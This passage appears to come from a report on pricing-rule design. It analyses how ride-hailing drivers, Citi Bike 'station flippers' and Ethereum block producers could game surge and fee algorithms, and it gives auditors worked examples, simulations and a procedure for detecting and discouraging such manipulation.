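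### When a higher fare drives riders away

The analysis so far assumes that riders will pay any fare. Schröder and colleagues then let the number of riders fall in a straight line as the fare rises. They set the base fare to 1 and try two rates of loss. With a $10 base fare, these rates mean that each extra dollar drives away 1.5% or 3% of the original riders. The platform still calculates the surge from everyone who looked at the price, including those who then leave.

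In the third case, where D is 1.8 and the maximum surge is $12, a driver who stays online earns $9.00 if the other driver stays and $15.33 if the other logs off. These earnings are the same at all three rates of loss.

| Riders lost per extra dollar | Logging off alone | Logging off together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12.27 | $19.80 | Both log off |
| 1.5% | $10.06 | $16.24 | Both log off |
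| 3% | $7.85 | $12.67 | Prisoner's dilemma |

At a loss of 3% per dollar, a driver who logs off alone comes back to a better fare but finds a second customer only 51% of the time, down from 80%. A smaller loss is enough to change the stag hunt. With a D of 1.5 and the same surge, a loss of 1.5% per dollar turns it into a prisoner's dilemma, because a driver then earns $13.53 if both log off and $14 by staying online while the other logs off.

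Near the base fare, these rates correspond to price elasticities of −0.15 and −0.3. Both are inelastic, but they lead to different predictions. An auditor therefore needs a local estimate precise enough to distinguish between such values, not just evidence that riders respond "very little" to price, as Castillo found in Houston.

Sometimes only one driver logs off. If D is 2, the maximum surge is $12 and each extra dollar drives away 3% of riders, a driver who logs off alone earns $10.24 instead of $10, while the one who stays online earns $16. Neither would earn more by switching, although the driver who logged off may resent the arrangement. Schröder and colleagues also find that a smaller maximum surge can make withholding more attractive when riders are sensitive to price, because it drives fewer of them away.

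### From two drivers to a parking lot

For a larger group, Schröder and colleagues consider equal numbers of riders and drivers. The surge is then the maximum surge times the share of drivers who log off. Suppose there are 100 of each, the base fare is $10, the maximum surge is $12 and each extra dollar drives away 3% of riders. If 60 drivers log off, the fare rises to $17.20 and about 78 riders still want a car. The 40 drivers who stayed online take 40 of them. The 60 who come back compete for the other 38 or so, so each has a 64% chance of a trip and earns $11.01 on average.

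Every driver does better than the $10 they would have earned with all 100 online, but those who stayed online do much better than those who logged off. A driver who defects from the group by staying online lowers the fare by 12 cents and is certain to earn $17.08. Defecting therefore gains that driver about $6, more than half the base fare, and costs each of the others very little.

A driver acting alone can still profit in a small group. With as many riders as drivers, logging off alone beats having everyone online as long as the number of drivers is no more than

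(1 − loss per dollar × maximum surge) / (loss per dollar × base fare)

For the same $10 fare and $12 surge, withholding pays for a driver acting alone among at most two drivers if each extra dollar deters 3% of riders, five if it deters 1.5%, and 18 if it deters 0.5%. A late-night train station with a handful of cars may therefore need closer attention than its size suggests, because drivers there could profit from withholding without coordinating.

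A group can also withhold too much. If each extra dollar drives away 5% of riders, average pay is highest, at $11.25, when about 42 of the 100 drivers log off. If all 100 log off, they average $8.80, less than if none had. With 42 logged off, the 58 who stay online earn $15 each while the 42 expect to earn $6, so the drivers would have to take turns or share the money. Tripathy, Bai and Heese, in *Driver collusion in ride-hailing platforms*, study a related arrangement under a threshold rule, in which some drivers deactivate to trigger the surge.

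### The simulation with 160 drivers

These games are played once, whereas drivers continually enter and leave a real airport lot. Schröder and colleagues therefore simulated 160 drivers who serve one airport, with values loosely based on Reagan National. Riders arrive at random, two a minute on average. A round trip takes about 30 minutes, the base fare is $16 and the maximum surge is $20. The surge starts when fewer than 60 drivers are waiting online. Each rider has a maximum acceptable fare between $16 and $54, checks the price every two minutes, and gives up after ten.

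With everyone online, about 100 drivers are waiting at any time, so there is no real shortage and almost never a surge. The average driver waits 50 minutes for each 30-minute trip. The simulation compared three ways of behaving:

| Drivers' behavior | Average hourly pay | Lowest driver's hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Always online | $12.07 | Close to the average |
| Log off for up to 20 minutes, once per trip | $13.64 | $12.98 |
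| Stay offline as long as the group benefits | $14.43 | $11.23 |

Taking turns raised average pay by 13%, and even the worst-paid driver earned more than the average driver who was always online. It also produced a series of short price surges of similar height, much like those the researchers had recorded at Reagan National. Full cooperation raised the average by 20% and kept the fare permanently high, but left some drivers worse off than if nobody had withheld.

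The platform in this simulation recalculates the price instantly, so the fare falls as soon as drivers come back, and they cannot collect the surge they caused. They profit because other drivers withhold for them later. Quick recalculation makes the trick the airport drivers described unprofitable, but a group can still raise its pay by taking turns.

The simulation is weaker evidence that drivers would behave this way, because its drivers are programmed to follow a strategy that raises the group's earnings and none of them tries to cheat. In the calculation for the full-cooperation case, about 57% of drivers are offline at any time, and those online earn $27.14 per trip and start a trip about every 49 minutes. A driver who cheated by never taking a turn offline would earn about $33 an hour, more than twice the group's average.

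### Why a large group can hold together

The temptation to cheat is an old objection to this kind of scheme. mathbabe's *Uber drivers’ collective action problem* (2015) described Blinkr, an app for coordinating switch-offs. A reader replied that the one driver who doesn't cooperate earns more, and asked how anyone would catch the cheaters.

Yu and colleagues show that in some places it doesn't pay for a driver to log on early while the others stay offline. They model a region, such as a city center, with so many drivers that no single one affects the price. A lone driver there has to serve riders from all over the region, so pickups take longer. In the model, average pickup time is proportional to 1/nᵅ, where n is the number of available drivers and α is usually between 1/3 and 1/2. With α at 1/2, going from 100 drivers to one makes the average pickup ten times longer. The lone driver would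 earn nothing during the pickup and then collect a fare set before the price had finished rising.

Drivers must also have no reason to log off before the others while the price is falling. Yu and colleagues find that this is true when drivers lose enough by waiting, because they then prefer a trip at the current fare to a long wait for the next peak. Under these conditions, logging off and returning together is a Nash equilibrium, though it lowers drivers' total payoff in markets with enough drivers and riders.

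Long pickups can't explain the withholding at Reagan National, where all the drivers waited in one lot and the first one back online had no farther to drive than the others. In *Overpriced?* (2020), a press release about the work of Schröder and colleagues, Philip Marszal, one of the researchers, points out that the drivers there know each other. In the first two-driver case, cheating earns a driver an extra $1.25 once ($11 instead of $9.75). If the other driver then refuses to cooperate, the cheater loses $2.25 each time they meet afterwards. Cheating pays only if the chance of another meeting is below 36%, and the airport drivers repeated the maneuver several times a night.

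In a group of 100, one cheater may go unnoticed, and the others are unlikely to give up a profitable scheme to punish a single driver. But a cheater has few customers to pick up during a short absence. In a lot like the simulated one, about four requests arrive in two minutes, so only about four of the 100 drivers can profit by staying online, and the rest can see them leave. This is probably why the scheme could survive a few defectors, and why the driver who told WJLA that everyone took part may have been exaggerating only slightly.

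### Testing the assumptions

**Instant return.** In the simulation, time spent offline still counts towards a driver's place in the queue. Airports may have a different rule. Uber's driver page *Fahrten am Zurich International Airport (ZRH)* warns that going offline sends a driver to the back of the virtual queue. With 100 drivers waiting and two requests a minute, a driver at the front would lose about 50 minutes, worth $10 at $12 an hour, which is most of a $13 surge.

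But if everyone logs off at once, they all lose their places, and someone has to be first when they return. The rule then hurts drivers near the front and helps those near the back, which makes it harder for the group to agree. It also rewards drivers who break the agreement and stay online, because they move ahead of everyone who logged off. Uber's *Airport regulations* describes a second obstacle at another airport, where requests go to drivers outside the waiting zone when no drivers are in it. The group may come back to fewer customers than it expected, even if no rider has refused the fare.

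**A shared estimate of demand.** The drivers in these games know D, and drivers at an airport can estimate it closely. David-Maximilian Storch, another of the researchers, suggests in *Overpriced?* that they have learned when planes bring hurried business travelers whose employers pay. Larger errors cost a driver more. Suppose the maximum surge is $12 and a driver logs off alone, believing D is 1.8. If D is actually 1.5, the driver earns $7 instead of $7.50. If it is 1.2, the driver earns $2.40 instead of $6. Drivers with different estimates of demand will also disagree about when to log off.

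The theory also assumes that drivers know the pricing rule and respond to it perfectly. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026) criticizes earlier theoretical work for this assumption, and points out that the studies of real drivers didn't vary what drivers were told about the rule. Real drivers work from experience and rumor, so they may miss a profitable opportunity or keep trying an unprofitable one.

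The calculations so far assume no penalties. Uber's community guidelines for Brazil list coordinating an artificial price change, alone or with others, as a kind of fraud for which a driver can lose their account. Including this risk means subtracting the expected penalty from the pay for logging off. In the stag hunt above, logging off with the other driver brings $2.50 more than staying online. If losing the account would cost a driver $5,000, a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing it each time removes that advantage. The threat may therefore deter drivers even if enforcement is rare, provided they believe it. In the third case the advantage is $4.47, so the chance would have to be nearly twice as high to remove it.

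**No rival platform.** When riders can switch to a second app, more of them leave for each dollar the price rises. Drivers can switch too, and PBS reported that most drivers in Möhlmann and Zalmanson's research also used rival platforms. A driver who logs off Uber and takes a Lyft trip loses less by withholding, but won't be there to collect Uber's surge. At Reagan National the drivers switched off both apps, so riders who turned to the other company would have met the same shortage. An auditor should count a rival as competition only if it has drivers outside the group.

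### A procedure for one location

The same arithmetic works for any number of drivers. An auditor needs the pricing rule and local records, and should do the calculation separately for each place and time of day, because citywide averages hide the busy quarter-hours when withholding pays.

1. Count the drivers who could take a trip before the next price update. Include those who have just logged off but are still nearby.
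2. Estimate how many riders will want a trip in that period at the base fare. App openings are a better guide than completed trips, which leave out the people who saw the price and gave up.
3. Use the rule to calculate the fare with everyone online, with one driver missing, and so on up to all of them.
4. Estimate how many riders would still book at each fare. Past surges caused by concerts or bad weather can help, though those riders may have been unusually keen to get a car.
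5. Give the drivers who stayed online their customers first. Divide the remaining riders among those who logged off to get each one's chance of a trip, which can't exceed 100%. Multiply it by the fare, then subtract the value of lost time, a lost place in the queue and any expected penalty.
6. Compare logging off alone with having everyone online, logging off together with having everyone online, and staying in the group with defecting from it.
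7. Repeat the calculation with higher and lower demand and with different rates of rider loss, and note whether the answers change.

Suppose ten drivers wait at a train station and each train brings eight riders who want a car. The base fare is $10, the maximum surge is $12, each extra dollar drives away 2% of riders, and drivers lose nothing by logging off.

| Drivers who log off | Fare | Riders who book | Expected pay for logging off | Expected pay for staying online |
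|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 | 8.0 | – | $8.00 |
| 1 | $10.00 | 8.0 | $0 | $8.89 |
| 5 | $14.50 | 7.3 | $6.61 | $14.50 |
| 6 | $16.00 | 7.0 | $8.11 | $16.00 |
| 9 | $20.50 | 6.3 | $12.12 | $20.50 |
| 10 | $22.00 | 6.1 | $13.38 | – |

A driver who logs off alone earns nothing, because the nine who remain can serve all eight riders. Those who log off earn more than the $8 each driver would make if everyone stayed online only when at least six of the ten take part. If all ten take part, each expects $13.38, but a driver who defects by staying online earns $20.50. With a single train, this is a prisoner's dilemma and the drivers should stay online. If one defection would break up the group, cooperation pays as long as the chance of meeting again for another train is above 57%. The auditor should therefore find out how often the same drivers wait there together.

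## Choosing how fast and how often the price changes

The drivers at Reagan National needed the fare to stay high for a while after they came back. How long it does so depends on three speeds:

- how often the rule reads its signals, which the update interval determines
- how far the price may move per minute, which is the rate limit
- how fast the priced agents can leave and return

Suppose the drivers in a lot switch off their apps for two minutes, the surge climbs to $12, and riders request two trips a minute. If the surge disappears the moment the drivers return, they collect none of it. If it falls by $6 a minute, it lasts two more minutes, and the four trips in that time carry an average surge of $6, for a total of $24. If it falls by $1 a minute, it lasts 12 minutes, and 24 trips bring in $144. The drivers' gain depends on how much faster they can return than the price can adjust.

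A long update interval widens that gap because the price can't move between readings. With a five-minute interval and no rate limit, drivers who return just after a reading collect the full $12 on ten trips. A platform can also narrow the gap by slowing the drivers down, for example with a freeze period after logging off, during which they can't log back on.

### Fifteen minutes at Broadway and 53rd Street

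Citi Bike, New York's bike-sharing system, shows how much a long update interval can be worth. Riders take bikes from one docking station and leave them at another, so some stations run empty while others fill up. Lyft, which operates the system, employs people to move bikes between stations, and since 2016 the Bike Angels program has also rewarded members for moving them.

In 2024, taking a bike from a completely full station earned up to four points, and docking it at an empty one earned up to four more. Members who moved at least four bikes in 24 hours got triple points. Lyft paid 20 cents a point, so the most that one ride could earn was

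(4 + 4) × 3 = 24 points

24 × $0.20 = $4.80

Christopher Maag of the New York Times spent several days in Midtown running behind riders who had worked out how to earn this maximum repeatedly. *Gaming a bike sharing algorithm* (2024) quotes his story, and a forum post, *NYC side hustle on bikes*, reproduces it. At 10 a.m. on a Tuesday in August, seven riders began moving bikes one block, from a station at Broadway and 53rd Street to another on Seventh Avenue. By 10:14 the first station was empty and the second was full. Lyft recalculated the rewards every 15 minutes, and at 10:15 it began offering $4.80 for each bike returned to the first station, so the riders turned around and started taking the bikes back.

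Riders could repeat this every 15 minutes, as Chris Person explains in *My Grueling Quest To Buy A Switch 2 By Riding Citi Bikes*. Once they had moved all the bikes back, the next update offered the maximum reward for moving them the other way. This became known as station flipping.

On another morning, in September, people watching an online map of the system saw 22 of the 77 bikes at the Broadway station disappear in four minutes, a pace that would empty it in 14. If riders earned $4.80 for each of the 77 bikes they rode back, seven riders would make about $53 each in a quarter of an hour. Nobody seems to have kept that up for long. In Fox 5 NY's *Lyft cracking down on Citi Bike riders cashing in big*, Mark Epperson, an actor who took part, said that he made $1,000 to $2,000 a month over the summer and that some riders who did nothing else made $7,000 or $8,000. Earning the $6,000 a month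 in the Times headline would take 1,250 rides at the maximum rate.

The bike shortage at Broadway was real while it lasted, unlike the airport shortage. Nobody could get a bike there, though a station one block away was full of bikes.

Faster updates would have greatly reduced the riders' pay but not eliminated it. Suppose two neighboring stations have 40 docks each, and one is full of bikes while the other is empty. If Lyft updates the reward every 15 minutes, a crew that moves all 40 bikes before the next update earns 24 points for each, or 960 in total. If Lyft instead recalculates after every bike, and the reward falls in even steps to zero once each station has 20, the first 20 rides earn 252 points in total. The other 20 rides earn nothing, but the crew still needs them to set up the return journey. The crew therefore averages 6.3 points ($1.26) a ride instead of 24.

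The crew still makes money because the rule pays people for evening out the stations and doesn't charge them for undoing it. Bike Angels did mildly penalize rides in the wrong direction, which ended a member's run of double or triple points. This never affected the flippers under the 15-minute reset, because all their rides went in the direction rewarded at the latest reading, but with constant updates it would have affected them every round. Seven riders sharing 20 paid rides would also get about three each, too few to reach triple points again.

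### Lyft's response

Riders told Maag that Lyft had tolerated flipping for years. In late August 2024, the company emailed the riders involved, saying that many of their points seemed to come from station flipping and that they could lose their place in the program. A few days later, six of them were back at the theater but riding longer routes. The September morning when 22 bikes disappeared came after the warning, and the two stations kept emptying and filling for three hours.

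The security writer Bruce Schneier (2024), in *Hacking the “Bike Angels” System for Moving Bikeshares*, suggested detecting the flippers and banning them. His readers proposed changing the rule. One suggested resetting the rewards at random times. A crew would then risk an update halfway through its work, when the stations were balanced and the rewards low, but if it finished in time it could wait for the next update. Another reader suggested offering smaller rewards at an empty station when a full one is nearby. This looks better, because moving bikes one block doesn't change how many there are in the neighborhood.

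Lyft changed both its terms and its algorithm. Lyft's *Bike Angels Terms & Conditions* (2024), updated that November, forbids members from moving bikes between stations in a way that raises the points on offer. It also lets the company cap earnings and take back points that came from "unintended exploitation of the algorithm". Under the terms, offers often change "on a minute-by-minute basis", which suggests faster updates but doesn't establish a new interval. According to Person, each station's reward now depends partly on its past bike counts as well as its current one. A crew that empties a station for 15 minutes changes that history very little. The drawback is that some stations now offer rewards that don't match the number of bikes there.

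Accounts of the reward differ. Person writes that Lyft replaced cash with gift cards and cut the value of 1,000 points from $200 to $150, and he redeemed 3,000 points at that rate in December 2025. Now I Know's *The Loophole That Gets You Paid for Riding a Bike* says Lyft halved the reward, to $10 for 100 points. Citi Bike's *Rewards* lists gift cards from $10 for 100 points to $200 for 1,000. The rate probably depends on how many points a member redeems at once, and the top figure on Citi Bike's list is probably out of date. At Person's rate of 15 cents a point, the best possible ride pays $3.60.

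A lower rate makes flipping less attractive, but it cuts everyone else's reward in the same proportion. Lyft told Maag that fewer than ten of the program's tens of thousands of members had flipped stations. Person says the cut was needless because the warnings and the new algorithm had already solved the problem.

Agents can also find ways to move faster. Person carried a folding electric scooter on his shoulder to shorten the walk back between rides, which let him fit in more trips before the rewards changed. Van Pelt (2026), in *I Tried to Dethrone New York City’s Greatest Citi Bike Angel*, describes riding a Citi Bike while steering his own bike alongside it. Neither was flipping stations, and both advise against copying them. But a designer who times an honest member on foot will underestimate how fast a determined member can move.

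### Uber's five-minute clock

Uber's fares once changed on a similar schedule. In 2015, Chen and colleagues measured updates every five minutes, within the same 35 seconds of each interval. About 40% of surges lasted one interval and 20% lasted two. The surge multiplier was most closely related to the difference between supply and demand over the previous five minutes.

Drivers who knew when the price updated could have timed an absence around it. How long they needed to stay away would depend on how Uber counted them, which the measurements don't show. If Uber counted drivers at a single moment, an absence of under a minute could have been enough. If it averaged the count over five minutes, 100 drivers who all left for two minutes would have counted as 60. Under the simple surge formula, with 100 riders and a maximum surge of $20, the surge would then be $8 instead of $20.

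Chen and colleagues also tried to forecast the next multiplier from supply, demand and the current price. Their best model, which covered only rush hours, explained 43% of the variation in Manhattan and 57% in San Francisco, though drivers who create a surge themselves don't need to forecast it.

From April 2015, random Uber customers received the multiplier from the previous interval, usually for 20 to 30 seconds. Uber's engineers traced this to a bug after the researchers reported it. An auditor should record the prices that reach people's phones, which may lag behind the update schedule in the design documents.

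### A price that rises and falls in a cycle

Platforms also limit how far a price can move at once. Yu and colleagues say this is mainly because erratic prices annoy riders and because drivers need time to reach a surge before it ends. Their model sets fixed limits on how fast the price can rise and fall.

Riders and drivers arrive in a region at a steady pace. If drivers always stay online, the platform can bring the price to the level that gives the highest total welfare, meaning the value of the trips to riders minus the cost of everyone's waiting time. But drivers can instead all log off when the price falls to some lower level and return when it has risen to an upper one. While nobody is online, the platform raises the price as fast as the limit allows. When the drivers return, along with those who arrived in the meantime, there are too many of them for the current price, so the platform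 lowers it again. This is a price cycle, and its length is

period = (upper price − lower price) × (1/maximum rise per unit of time + 1/maximum fall per unit of time)

In the worked example, one driver and five riders arrive per unit of time. The most a rider will pay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best steady price is 0.8, because one rider in five will pay it, which gives each driver one customer. The price can rise or fall by 0.1 per unit of time, and drivers log off at 0.3 and return at 0.9. The period is 0.6 × (10 + 10), or 12 units, of which drivers spend six offline and six online.

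Twelve drivers arrive during one cycle, and all must find riders in the six time units when they are online. They need two riders per time unit instead of one, so the price has to average 0.6 while they work. Most trips happen when the price is near its lowest, and the average rider who gets a car pays only about 0.53.

| Surplus per unit of time | Steady price | Price cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Riders | 0.1000 | 0.2375 |
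| Drivers | 0.7325 | 0.1610 |
| Total welfare | 0.8325 | 0.3985 |

Drivers lose 78% of their surplus, which is their pay minus the cost of their time. About half the loss comes from lower fares and half from longer waits. In a second example, where the price can rise twice as fast as it falls, their surplus drops from 0.56 to 0.2584.

Both examples are Nash equilibria, so no driver would gain by stopping alone. The drivers would all have to stop together, which is why they would keep up a practice that costs them so much.

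Yu and colleagues prove that any such stable cycle hurts drivers as a group if the market is dense enough for pickups to be short. When the price can rise and fall equally fast, an exception is possible only if demand would at least double after a price cut equal to the full cost of a pickup, counting both the rider's and the driver's time. In the worked example, that cut would raise demand by 22.5%. The proof also requires the distribution of riders' willingness to pay to meet a technical condition, as many common distributions do.

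Riders gain in the model because the number of trips stays the same while the average fare falls. But 30 riders arrive during the six units when every driver is offline, and none of them gets a car. Yu and colleagues assume that these riders leave at once and lose no time, but acknowledge that some real riders would wait, which would reduce the gain. The cycle also gives cars to riders who value the trip less. The average trip is worth 0.76 to its rider in the cycle, compared with 0.9 at the steady price.

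Drivers lose money in the price cycle, but taking turns offline raised their pay by 13% in the simulation of Reagan National. The main difference is how low the fare can go. In the simulation, it never falls below the base fare, which is what drivers get when everyone stays online. In the price cycle, it falls far below its usual level while the platform finds customers for the crowd of drivers. Drivers at an airport with a guaranteed base fare probably face conditions closer to those in the simulation.

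### Why a slower rise is not enough

A lower rate limit makes drivers wait longer for a surge. Yu and colleagues find that lowering the limit narrows the range over which the price can cycle, but that a limit strict enough to end the cycles would be impractical. Staying offline for another minute can be profitable if the price rises in that minute by more than the driver's time is worth, which is about 33 cents at $20 an hour.

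The table applies this to a driver who waits for a $12 surge and finds a customer immediately afterwards.

| Maximum rise per minute | Minutes to reach $12 | Cost of the driver's time | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.00 | 2 | $0.67 | $11.33 |
| $1.00 | 12 | $4.00 | $8.00 |
| $0.50 | 24 | $8.00 | $4.00 |
| $0.33 | 36 | $12.00 | $0 |

The second column also shows how long riders would wait for the surge to reach $12 in a real shortage. After the concert at Madison Square Garden, the surge lasted a little over an hour, so a surge that took 36 minutes to rise would have come too late for much of the crowd.

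At an airport, even a 33-cent limit may be too high. The average driver in the simulated lot waits 50 minutes for a trip anyway. If time offline counts towards a place in the queue, a driver near the back loses almost nothing by logging off, so even a very slow price rise is worth waiting for. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend a price floor instead.

### Ethereum's base fee

Ethereum, a public blockchain, has a pricing rule that limits every step and that anyone can read. Users pay fees to have their transactions recorded in blocks. For each block, the network chooses one participant at random to decide which transactions go in. Participants who have locked up more of Ethereum's currency have a better chance. Since August 2021 every transaction has had to pay a base fee, which the network destroys. Users can add a tip, which goes to the producer of the block. After each block the rule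 sets

next base fee = base fee × (1 + 1/8 × (block size − target size) / target size)

A block can be at most twice the target size, so the base fee can rise or fall by no more than 12.5% per block. The fee responds to the size of the block, which the producer controls completely.

Roughgarden's *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (2020) analyzed the rule before Ethereum adopted it, assuming that producers care only about the current block. Such a producer does best by filling the block as intended. *Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism* (Azouvi, Goren and colleagues, 2023) dropped that assumption and found that a large producer can profit by leaving a block empty.

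Suppose the base fee is 100 and the usual tip is 4. A producer who leaves a block empty gives up those tips, and the base fee falls to 87.5. If the same producer also gets the next block, users who were willing to pay 104 in total can offer a much larger tip. In one of the paper's scenarios, users keep half of the usual tip, so the producer collects 12.5 + 2 = 14.5 per transaction instead of 4. If the producer fills this second block exactly to the target, the base fee also stays low for the third.

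The risk is that someone else produces the next block. With these numbers, the strategy is profitable on average for anyone who produces more than 4/14.5, or about 28%, of all blocks. One participant had over 30% at the time. If a participant with 30% uses the strategy, another with about 22% can gain by helping to keep the fee low, and the two don't need to communicate. A user could also pay a producer to leave a block empty, which is worthwhile if the user's own transactions would fill about a third of a normal block.

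These results come from simulations and a model with steady demand, not from an observed case on Ethereum. The model also assumes that users will notice the lower base fee and raise their tips. On the other hand, the strategy would be safer in practice than in the model, which assumes that producers don't know when their next turn will come. Real producers knew 32 to 62 blocks ahead.

Azouvi and colleagues compare several remedies. Their formulas show how long each rule would take to double the base fee after a sudden rise in demand.

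| Rule | Fall after one empty block | Full blocks needed to double the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Step of 1/8, as on Ethereum | 12.5% | 6 |
| Step of 1/16 | 6.25% | 12 |
| Step of 1/8, average of the last two blocks | 6.25% | 7 |
| Step of 1/8, weighted average that halves a block's influence each time | 6.25% | 7 |

Halving the step raises the share that a manipulator needs from about 28% to 48%, but the fee then takes twice as long to double. A plain average makes the problem worse, although it appears to slow the fee less. The empty block stays in the average for a second round, so the fee remains 6.25% low even if somebody else fills the next block completely, and the manipulator gets another chance to profit. With the weighted average, the fee is only 3.3% low by then. In the simulations, the weighted average made manipulation unprofitable in many cases where it had been profitable. Azouvi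 and colleagues recommend this remedy, which makes the fee take one block longer to double in this example.

Even a weighted average may not help much with a surge price. Suppose 100 drivers all miss one reading under the simple formula, with 100 riders, a maximum surge of $20 and an update every two minutes. Without averaging, the surge is $20 for one interval. If the platform gives equal weight to the new reading and its previous average, the surge is $10, then $5, then $2.50, and keeps halving. These surges add up to $20, so the drivers collect the same total if each interval has the same number of trips. They may even collect more, because a smaller surge drives away fewer riders. Drivers in an airport lot are still there ten minutes later to collect the smaller surges, whereas a manipulator on Ethereum may not get the later blocks.

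### Speed in a real shortage

Of these settings, a shorter update interval does the least harm in a real shortage. It starts a needed surge and ends a false one sooner. But in a small zone with few cars, one driver finishing a trip can change the price, and very frequent updates would pass every such change on to riders.

A limit on how fast the price can rise has a bigger drawback. When the count of drivers falls, the platform can't tell from the count alone whether the missing drivers have found passengers or are waiting in the lot with their apps off, so the limit delays the surge equally in both cases.

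A faster fall has no such drawback for riders, because by then the drivers are back online and the shortage has ended. In the price-cycle model, if the price falls twice as fast as it rises, drivers who leave and return together spend two thirds of each cycle offline instead of half. But drivers who crossed town for a genuine surge may arrive to find it gone. A sharp cut can also give a driver a reason to log off alone. In another example from Yu and colleagues, 14 drivers are waiting and the platform cuts the price to clear the crowd. The price takes 11.4 units of time to return to normal, and for more than half of that time a driver would do better to go offline and wait.

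The acceptable delay depends on how quickly real conditions change. A bike station in a residential area may empty over a morning, so Lyft can factor in past counts and still respond in time. When a theater lets out 2,000 people at 10:30 p.m., the fare has to rise within minutes. Any rate limit that allows that rise also allows drivers parked outside to produce the same rise on a quiet night.

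## Setting thresholds, caps and floors

Besides deciding how fast a price can move, a designer decides when a surge starts and how high or low the price can go. Drivers who work the same lot every night can learn these settings by watching the app. They then know how many of them have to log off to start a surge and how much they will earn from it.

### How many drivers a group hides

Tripathy and colleagues model a platform that charges a surge fare when utilization passes a threshold and a base fare otherwise. They define utilization as requests per hour divided by the number of trips the online drivers could complete in an hour. Drivers who collude take turns going offline and share the earnings equally. An earlier version of the model appears in Tripathy's 2021 dissertation, *Optimal Strategies in Platform Economies*. Tripathy writes there that researchers at Didi, the dominant Chinese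 ride-hailing company, told the research team that Didi drivers were switching off their apps together to trigger surges.

Riders care about both the fare and the wait. A rider requests a trip if

value of the trip ≥ fare + waiting cost × utilization²

Squared utilization is a rough substitute for the expected wait, and the waiting cost measures how much riders dislike waiting. In an invented example, 100 people an hour consider a ride, and the most each would pay for an immediate one is spread evenly between $0 and $50. The base fare is $10, the surge fare is $25, the waiting cost is $20 and the threshold is 50%. Each of the 80 drivers can complete two trips an hour.

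With all 80 drivers online, utilization is 45%, and about 72 riders an hour pay $719 in total. At the surge fare and 50% utilization, the wait costs each rider $20 × 0.5², or $5, so only the 40 people who value a trip at $30 or more request one. They pay 40 × $25, or $1,000 an hour in total. Forty requests are half of what 40 drivers can handle, so the surge lasts as long as 40 or fewer drivers are online.

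Hiding more drivers would not raise the fare any further. It would make riders wait longer, and some would give up. Total fares fall to $894 an hour with 30 drivers online and to $725 with 20. The group therefore keeps online the largest number that still triggers the surge, which is

drivers online = requests at the threshold / (trips per driver per hour × threshold)

The example holds the number of drivers at 80. In the full model, higher pay also attracts more drivers, who join the rotation and reduce each driver's share.

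A higher threshold makes collusion less profitable, because the group has to hide more drivers and loses more riders.

| Threshold | Most drivers online during a surge | Total fares per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | $1,000 |
| 60% | 29 | $881 |
| 70% | 21 | $746 |
| 80% | 15 | $603 |

With an 80% threshold, colluding brings in less than the $719 that the drivers collect when everyone is online. But the higher threshold delays help in a real shortage. If only 20 drivers are in the area, all of them are busy all the time at the base fare. The 80% threshold would still prevent a surge, because their utilization at $25 would be only 72%.

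### Riders' patience and the platform's profit

Tripathy finds that drivers collude when riders are moderately sensitive to waiting, and suggests that this is more likely at airports and concert venues, where people have few other ways to travel.

The example shows the upper limit. If the waiting cost is $50 instead of $20, a half-busy fleet deters riders as much as a $12.50 fare increase would. Colluding then brings in $625 an hour, less than the $640 when everyone is online.

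At the lower end, drivers have two reasons not to collude. Riders who hardly mind waiting keep making requests when drivers are busy, so the surge may start without collusion. If it doesn't, the surge fare may drive away so many riders that total fares fall. The second reason depends on a simplification. Under the model's equations, total fares can fall in this way only if utilization at the base fare is already above the threshold, when an ordinary rule would have started a surge. The upper limit is therefore more useful to an auditor than the lower one.

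The platform can gain from collusion too. If it keeps 20% of every fare, its income in the original example rises from $144 to $200 an hour. When the platform keeps the same percentage of both fares, anything that raises the drivers' total pay in this model also raises the platform's income. The platform loses only if it gives drivers a larger share of the surge fare. If it kept 10% of that fare, for example, it would earn $100 an hour instead of $144.

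Tripathy suggests that this may explain why platforms have not done more to stop collusion. The dissertation's numerical example is weak evidence for that, because its surge fare is seven times the base fare and its riders request more than twice as many trips at the base fare as the drivers could handle. The model also leaves out later effects. In the example, 32 fewer riders an hour get a car, and some of those riders may switch to a rival or complain to a regulator.

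### A step or a gradual curve

Under a two-fare rule, a single driver can change the fare substantially. In the example, the surge ends when the 41st driver logs on, and the fare drops by $15. When 80 drivers are online, even ten of them logging off changes nothing. Small groups of drivers can therefore gain by staying offline only when supply is close to the threshold.

With a gradual curve, each absence moves the price a little, and such a curve would have been better for New York's drivers. In the earlier example, crossing the threshold in the city's pay formula cut minimum pay by 10%. The cut would have been 2% if the formula had always used the actual rate.

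A step can also make the fare unstable when nobody is colluding. With 41 drivers online in the ride-hailing example, utilization is 72% at the base fare, so a surge starts. At the surge fare, utilization falls to 49%, so the surge ends. Tripathy's model avoids this by starting a surge only if utilization would stay above the threshold at the higher fare. Yu and colleagues mention separate work by Freund and van Ryzin on cycles in driver supply caused by having only two prices.

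Engineers often deal with such switching by setting a lower threshold for turning something off than for turning it on. If the surge ended only when utilization fell below 40%, the fare would stay at $25 with 41 drivers online. But it would also stay at $25 with 54, so a group that had triggered the surge could bring back 14 more drivers and collect $1,088 an hour instead of $1,000.

A curve that starts at zero and rises only after supply has fallen well below its usual level avoids a sudden jump and doesn't reward a single driver for going offline on an ordinary evening. A large group can still exploit it, as in the simulated airport lot, where drivers raised their pay under this kind of curve by taking turns offline.

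### Choosing fares on the assumption that drivers may hide

In the model above, the platform's fares are fixed in advance. *Hiding in plain sight* (Bai, Heese and Tripathy, 2023) lets the platform set both fares and drivers' pay, knowing that drivers may hide. It compares the most profitable policy with a simpler one that adds a bonus to regular pay. Under both policies, drivers' total earnings rise with the number available, so the group has no reason to hide anyone. The bonus policy often performs almost as well as the most profitable one.

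Changing the fares alone can achieve part of this. If the base fare in the example rises from $10 to $16.50, the 80 drivers collect $1,009 an hour with everyone online, slightly more than the $1,000 from colluding. About 61 riders an hour get a car, compared with 72 at $10 if everyone stayed online and 40 when drivers collude. Whether this works depends on the number of drivers. On a night with only 50, the drivers would earn $906 an hour with everyone online and $1,000 if ten of them went offline.

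Bai and colleagues find that collusion does the most harm when potential demand is large and few drivers work in nearby areas. This seems to conflict with the earlier model, in which the risk to the platform falls when more riders arrive. The difference probably comes from the fares, since a platform that has already set profitable fares for a busy market has more to lose than one whose fares were wrong to begin with.

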